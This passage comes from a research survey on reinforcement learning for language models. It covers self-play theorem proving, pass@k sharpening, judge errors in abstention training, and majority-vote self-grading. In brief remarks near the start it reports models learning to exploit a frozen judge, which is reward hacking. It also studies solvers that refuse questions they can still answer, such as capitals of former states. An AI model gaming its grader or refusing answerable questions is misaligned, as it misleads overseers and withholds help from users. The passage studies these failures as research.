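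With the guide, the length of the conclusions and the share of disjunctions stayed close to those of the original theorems. A proposer can learn to exploit a frozen judge, as the solver did in the Countdown experiment, but the disjunction counts, which a program can check, show that the proposer didn't exploit the guide through this particular fault.

However, people had told the guide what to look for. Bailey and colleagues did a long test run, read the problems, noted their flaws and changed the guide's prompt to penalise those flaws. The final rubric specifically mentions disjunctions. A program that rejected theorems with too many disjunctions might have stopped the same drift, but the study doesn't include that comparison. The guide also needed 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model followed the scoring format only 55% of the time. The examples were meant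 to teach the format, but they may also have taught some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement.

The solver can also cause the proposer to stop learning. Training the solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, made its attempts at each theorem nearly identical, so it proved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, and the system did no better than CISPO without self-play.

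These solve rates are all for theorems in the training set. People supplied the targets, so the guide only had to judge whether a problem was a useful step towards a known goal, not decide which kinds of mathematics were worth learning. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder targets will require a guide that learns from experience which practice problems lead to a solution.

### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can solve?

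The plateau in Bailey and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs relates to a wider dispute about whether such training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts, which researchers call sharpening. The dispute is mainly about training with known answers, but it matters even more for training without labels.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about nine percentage points when each had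 128 attempts. In a training run on competition mathematics, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model's solutions were also ones the base model was already likely to write. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised accuracy at every number of attempts, which suggests that reinforcement learning lacked new information. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer or larger training runs would change the result.

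Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how training with a sound verifier can lose correct answers. If a model solves a problem with probability w, the chance that a group of G samples contains no correct answer is

```
(1 − w)^G
```

If a model solves a problem with probability w = 1%, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. When they do, the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the shared parameters and makes the model's output less varied, so the rare correct answer may disappear before the model receives a reward for it. The original model had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training should therefore reduce the model's ability most on problems it originally solved only rarely.

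*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* tests a remedy based on this account. The original model first attempts each training problem eight times. If it fails every time, training keeps the new model's answers to that problem close to the original's instead of applying GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO. The method can only protect answers that the model can already find.

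Later studies found sharpening in other settings. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues tested agents that use tools over several steps, where base models might be expected to lack the necessary skills. They gave 14 base models simple instructions and a lenient way to call tools. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model solved more than 85% of tasks within 128 attempts, while its post-trained version solved 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model always solved from 0% to 26%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%.

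Oh and colleagues report a positive "sharpening tax" in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax compares how much models gain from extra attempts, not how many tasks they can solve. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so its pass@2 is 36%. If training makes it solve 80% of the tasks every time and the rest never, extra attempts no longer help, so the tax is positive even though the trained model solves more than twice as many tasks in two attempts. The pass@128 results are better evidence of lost coverage, though the researchers had turned off the post-trained models' thinking modes. Post-training also includes methods other than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole loss.

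Other results show that reinforcement learning can extend coverage. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. If coverage grows first and sharpening follows, studies can disagree because they measure different stages of training.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a pre-training checkpoint. When it followed supervised fine-tuning, it only sharpened the model, possibly because the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions. Sharpening is therefore common but not inevitable, as is also clear from the rise in pass@1024 that Cheng and colleagues measured on the BoxNet puzzle.

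Self-Guided Self-Play solved more theorems than repeated sampling from the unchanged model, and because Lean checked the proofs, none of them were lucky guesses. This suggests that practice problems can help a model prove theorems it couldn't prove before. But the solve rate counts every theorem that any version of the solver ever proved, so it can't fall even if the final model can no longer prove some of them. The model's pass@8 on the targets did rise steadily during training. Measuring the final model's pass@k at a much larger k would show how many theorems it can still prove.

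For training without labels, the risk is greater than Zhou's calculation implies, because a majority vote reinforces a mistake when a group contains no correct answer, whereas a sound verifier rewards nothing. *Steepest Paths First* measured the effect on 512 held-out problems. Majority-vote training raised pass@1 by 16.9 points over the base model, but pass@32 ended 4.9 points below it. On the 82 problems that the base model had failed in all 32 attempts, the trained model gave the base model's most common wrong answer 36% of the time, up from 22% before training.

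## What a trained model takes from its judge

A judge's mistakes matter most if they change how the solver answers questions outside the training set. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured this in 814 training runs. In each run a model learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The runs differed mainly in what supplied the reward (the grader).

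### When answering pays

The solvers were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each run used GRPO on 750 questions from one of three trivia sets (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) and tested the solver on about 750 others. The solver had to reply in a few words, without reasoning first. The reward was

```
1     if the grader accepts the answer
0.5   if the solver says "I don't know"
0     if the grader rejects the answer
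```

If the grader accepts an answer with probability p, answering earns an average reward of p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p. Abstaining always earns 0.5, so answering is better only when p is above one half. Doubling these rewards and subtracting 1 gives +1, 0 and −1, the scheme that *TruthRL* (2025) used on the same two models. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so both versions lead to the same training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) generalizes this to rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. Answering is then better only when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% for a penalty of 9.

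The rule creates an incentive but doesn't teach the solver to estimate p. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with four variants of such a reward and found no consistent improvement from the changes they tested.

Yue and Vance compared these graders:

- an answer key, which matches the answer against reference strings;
- five reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Granite families, which output a probability that the answer is correct;
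- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, also without a reference;
- the Qwen judge with the reference answer in its prompt;
- the solver's own majority vote, taken before training.

The small judges were too lenient for the solvers to learn to abstain. On PopQA, the Qwen judge at its default threshold of 0.5 accepted a third of one solver's wrong answers and half of the other's, and both solvers learned to answer almost everything. So Yue and Vance raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained solver's answers, and its knowledge could affect only which answers it rejected. Since 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were right, even a perfect judge at that setting would have had to reject more than half of the right ones.

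### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the solver learned to repeat it, but almost only on that question. A judge accepted its own solver's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

The result was even clearer with a grader whose mistakes had no pattern. It used a hash function, which turns text into an effectively random number, to choose which 35% of wrong question–answer pairs to reward. After training, the grader rewarded 83–85% of the solver's wrong answers to training questions but 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, about the rate expected by chance.

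The solver learned little from correct verdicts either. To test this, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained solver and had it abstain where the fewest samples agreed, on as many questions as the trained solver did. On a scale where answering everything correctly earns 100 and always abstaining earns 50, the solver trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. The solver trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and the one trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but neither lead was statistically clear.

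They also compared the solver's answers to each new question before and after training. Per hundred questions, training with Sonnet corrected 2.0 wrong answers and made 1.5 right ones wrong. Training on the solver's own vote, which contains no outside information, corrected 0.8 and made 1.1 wrong. Some answers therefore change whatever information the grader has. Compared with training on the vote, the net gain per hundred questions was 0.4 correct answers with the answer key, 0.8 with Sonnet and 1.2 with the judge that had the reference.

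A reward can only select among answers the solver already writes, and learning that one trivia answer is right does little to help it answer the next question. The solver can learn when its answers are reliable, but its 32 samples already contain most of that information. Training still saves computation because the trained solver decides in one pass.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found the same about choosing when to abstain. They compared models trained with *TruthRL* to the original models with a filter that withheld an answer when repeated samples differed in meaning. Both answered the same share of questions. The original models would have got wrong 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined and 84.6% of those that the filter blocked.

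Zhang and colleagues' results on accuracy are less consistent with the figure of one in a hundred. When they trained models only to answer correctly, and let them reason before answering, accuracy on test questions rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Yue and Vance's solvers couldn't reason before answering, and a KL penalty held them close to the original model. A grader's knowledge may help more when the solver has more room to change.

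The form of an answer was an exception, because a solver can use the same form for any question. With the OLMo judge, Llama began answering NQ-open questions in full sentences, twice as long as before, and correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

### Twelve answers about former capitals

Patterns in the questions also carried over. Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state, and Llama answered twelve of them correctly. At the strictest setting, where the threshold was about a 0.98 probability of being correct, the Qwen judge rejected eleven of those twelve even though it rated them as probably correct. For example, it gave "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a probability of 0.96.

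Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones. Afterwards, it declined to name 98% of those 187 and 1% of the present-day capitals. For example, it answered "I don't know" when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire, which it had named as Rome in all 32 samples before training.

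In this test, with four judges at the strictest setting, Llama refused to answer 89% to 98% of the questions about former capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 53% to 82%. Strictness alone explains part of the loss. When the answer key rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall abstention rate, Llama refused 50% and Qwen 19%.

To test whether the twelve answers caused the rest, the researchers removed the judge. They copied the Mistral judge's strict rejections onto the training questions, then set the verdicts on the twelve by hand and changed nothing else.

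| Correct former-capital answers rejected in training | Known former capitals Llama refuses | Known former capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections were at 9% and 54%. A second version used three Llama runs per condition and a more moderate threshold, at which the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve training answers and 90% when it rejected them. The lowest result with rejections was 79% and the highest without them was 13%, which is strong evidence that the twelve verdicts caused the difference.

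How the grader treated related questions also mattered. One grader rejected whole types of question but none about capitals. Its solvers abstained on about two-thirds of all new questions but on at most 2% of those about former capitals. Another grader rejected seven or eight of the twelve and at least half of the other capitals, and Llama then refused 60% of questions about present-day capitals and 95% of those about former ones. The solver seems to decide what to refuse by what distinguishes rejected training answers from accepted ones.

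The trained solver also separates former states from present-day ones more sharply than its judge does. At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge would reject 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The solver trained with that judge had refusal rates of 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones.

The loss extended to questions of the form "In what country is X?", which also drew many rejections in training. Of the new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples, it refused 83% after training with the strict judges, 42% after training with equally strict random rejections, and 3% after training with the answer key.

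Wrongly rejecting correct answers is less harmful in some other settings. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected correct answers written in a particular format. The models dropped the format and ended up about as accurate as with a sound verifier. In their experiments, the lasting damage came from systematically accepting wrong answers. The settings probably differ because a solver can avoid a rejected format but not the topic of a question. If the grader rejects right answers about the Ottoman Empire, the solver can increase its reward only by abstaining.

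### The answers are still there

Yue and Vance then blocked the words "I don't know", so the trained solver had to give its best answer. After training with the strict judges, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had declined to answer about, and Qwen for 90%. Training had mostly made the solver decline questions it could still answer correctly.

Training can also remove knowledge. On NQ-open, the answer key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because it only matched strings. In four of six Qwen runs with this key, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, those models were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training.

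### Why accuracy and abstention rates hide the loss

If a model stops answering one category of question, its score on a broad test falls only slightly. Of the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions, Llama knew the answers to 11 about the capitals of former states. Refusing all 11 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points and, because abstaining earns half a point, the reward by about 0.7.

The strict judges also did not make solvers refuse more known answers overall. Per hundred new questions, their solvers refused 25.5 answers they had known, compared with 26.6 for solvers that abstained equally often after random rejections. The judges did change which questions the solvers refused, but the totals don't capture this.

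The table shows Llama's results on PopQA. True reward is the training reward recalculated with either the answer key or an audit by Sonnet. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's audit on 93% of items.

| Grader | True reward, out of 100 | Questions it abstains on | Known former capitals it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 10% | 2% |
| Sonnet | 84.2 | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen judge with the reference | 85.9 | 11% | 0% |
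| Qwen judge, default threshold | 81.7 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, moderate threshold | 81.0 | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen judge, strictest threshold | 69.0 | 61% | 98% |
| Llama's own vote | 82.9 | 20% | 11% |

The strictest judge visibly lowers the reward, but the moderate judge's effect is harder to notice. Its solver earned nearly as much reward as with the default threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers, so a developer might well prefer it. But it lost 42% of the former capitals on average, and between 10% and 68% in single runs. At the same setting, solvers lost 38% with the Mistral judge, 7% with the OLMo judge and 3% with the Gemma judge.

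Yue and Vance recommend checking a judge before training by counting, for each kind of question, how often it rejects answers the solver gives consistently. This helps only if the questions are grouped in the right way. For Llama, capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of ten kinds, because most of those training questions were about familiar countries. At the moderate threshold, the count barely predicted which kinds of question the solver would refuse.

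### Five judges with the same doubts

A majority vote of the five small judges separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge did. When set to accept 35% of answers, the vote still rejected eleven of the twelve former-capital answers for Qwen and ten of the twelve for Llama. The Qwen solver then refused to give 85% of the former capitals it could previously name, and the Llama solver refused 95%.

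As in Zhou's ensembles, the judges shared many errors. When one of the four judges rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Adding more judges would probably not have helped much. In Kohli's panel, going from five judges to nine added only about 0.2 independent votes, and even unanimous verdicts were right just 90.9% of the time.

A better jury could still help if it allowed a looser threshold. Yue and Vance calculated that a jury tuned to accept as many wrong answers as a single judge does at a moderate threshold would reject only two to four of the twelve, while the single judges would reject four to eight. They did not train a solver with this jury.

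In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) got a small benefit from using pairs of judges on medical questions. Averaging two judges' scores gave a HealthBench result of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 that each produced alone. Ignoring answers on which the two strongly disagreed raised the result to 0.347. That filter can't remove a doubt that both judges share, because it only removes answers on which they disagree.

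### The solver's own vote as the grader

If little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, a grader without outside knowledge might do as well. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained solver. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key; otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". The votes stayed fixed during training, so the solver couldn't raise its reward by making its samples agree. In other experiments, majority-vote training collapsed when solvers did this, but none of these 18 runs collapsed.

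| Solver and questions | True reward, own vote | True reward, answer key | Agreement at which answers are right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 71.2 | 71.4 | 13 of 32 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 65.9 | 69.3 | 29 of 32 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 57.7 | 55.1 | 23 of 32 |
| Llama, PopQA | 82.9 | 83.7 | 8 of 32 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 80.5 | 81.0 | 16 of 32 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 60.9 | 59.8 | 14 of 32 |

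On average, training with the vote gained 0.2 points less than training with the answer key. The two NQ-open results make the vote look better than it is, because the answer key there was so unreliable. The Qwen figure for the key excludes the four collapsed runs. Training with Sonnet as the judge gained 2.0 points more than training with the vote, and training with the judge that had the reference gained 3.1 more, so outside knowledge still helped.

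The vote failed on TriviaQA with Qwen because that solver was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its samples agreed, the answer was right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded answering when abstaining would have been better. In two earlier runs with a cut-off of 27 matching samples, the vote matched the answer key. Choosing that cut-off requires labelled questions, and 100 of them still left a wide margin of error. The method is therefore label-free only if the developer guesses the cut-off.

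Models trained with the vote also kept most of the former capitals they had known, with Qwen refusing 9% of them and Llama 11%. The vote had rejected at most one of the twelve training answers, because each solver's samples usually agreed on them. The remaining loss probably reflects the solver's uncertainty. When all 32 samples had to agree, the vote rejected four of the twelve answers for Qwen and five for Llama, and the losses rose to 24% and 59%.

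### How far this applies to self-judging

Only the vote is strictly self-grading, and it compares answers without judging them. The finding that a solver can learn from its own fixed samples when to abstain therefore applies directly to training without labels, at least for short factual answers and models of this size.

The loss of categories came from judges that were separate models, but it is reasonable to infer that a self-judge could cause it too. The experiment with hand-set verdicts used no judge, so the pattern of rejections mattered rather than which model produced them. It is unknown whether a self-judge would reject whole kinds of correct answer. It might share the solver's confidence and accept them, or it might reject them because the solver is mildly uncertain, as the unanimous vote did. The study also did not test what happens when a self-judge keeps changing during training.

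The effect also depends on strict thresholds and on the option to refuse. At the default threshold, the judges caused the solver to lose almost no capitals. The judges' rejections carried over more weakly to three smaller solvers. There is no evidence yet for open-ended work. Yue and Vance had two judges score answers to 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories, but the rejections didn't concentrate in any category, which left nothing to train on.

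A judge copied from the solver may also pass on preferences that a different model would not. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a copy of the solver's base model a favourite animal, through an instruction or extra training. The solver, with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, wrote only lists of made-up syllables or numbers, and GRPO rewarded it according to how likely the judge would have been to write the same list. In 17 of 48 setups, the solver's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family. The shifts were small, and in several setups they didn't change which animal the solver named. Because the reward was a likelihood rather than a verdict on correctness, the experiment shows one way a self-judge could pass on a preference but doesn't measure how often ordinary self-judging does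 so.
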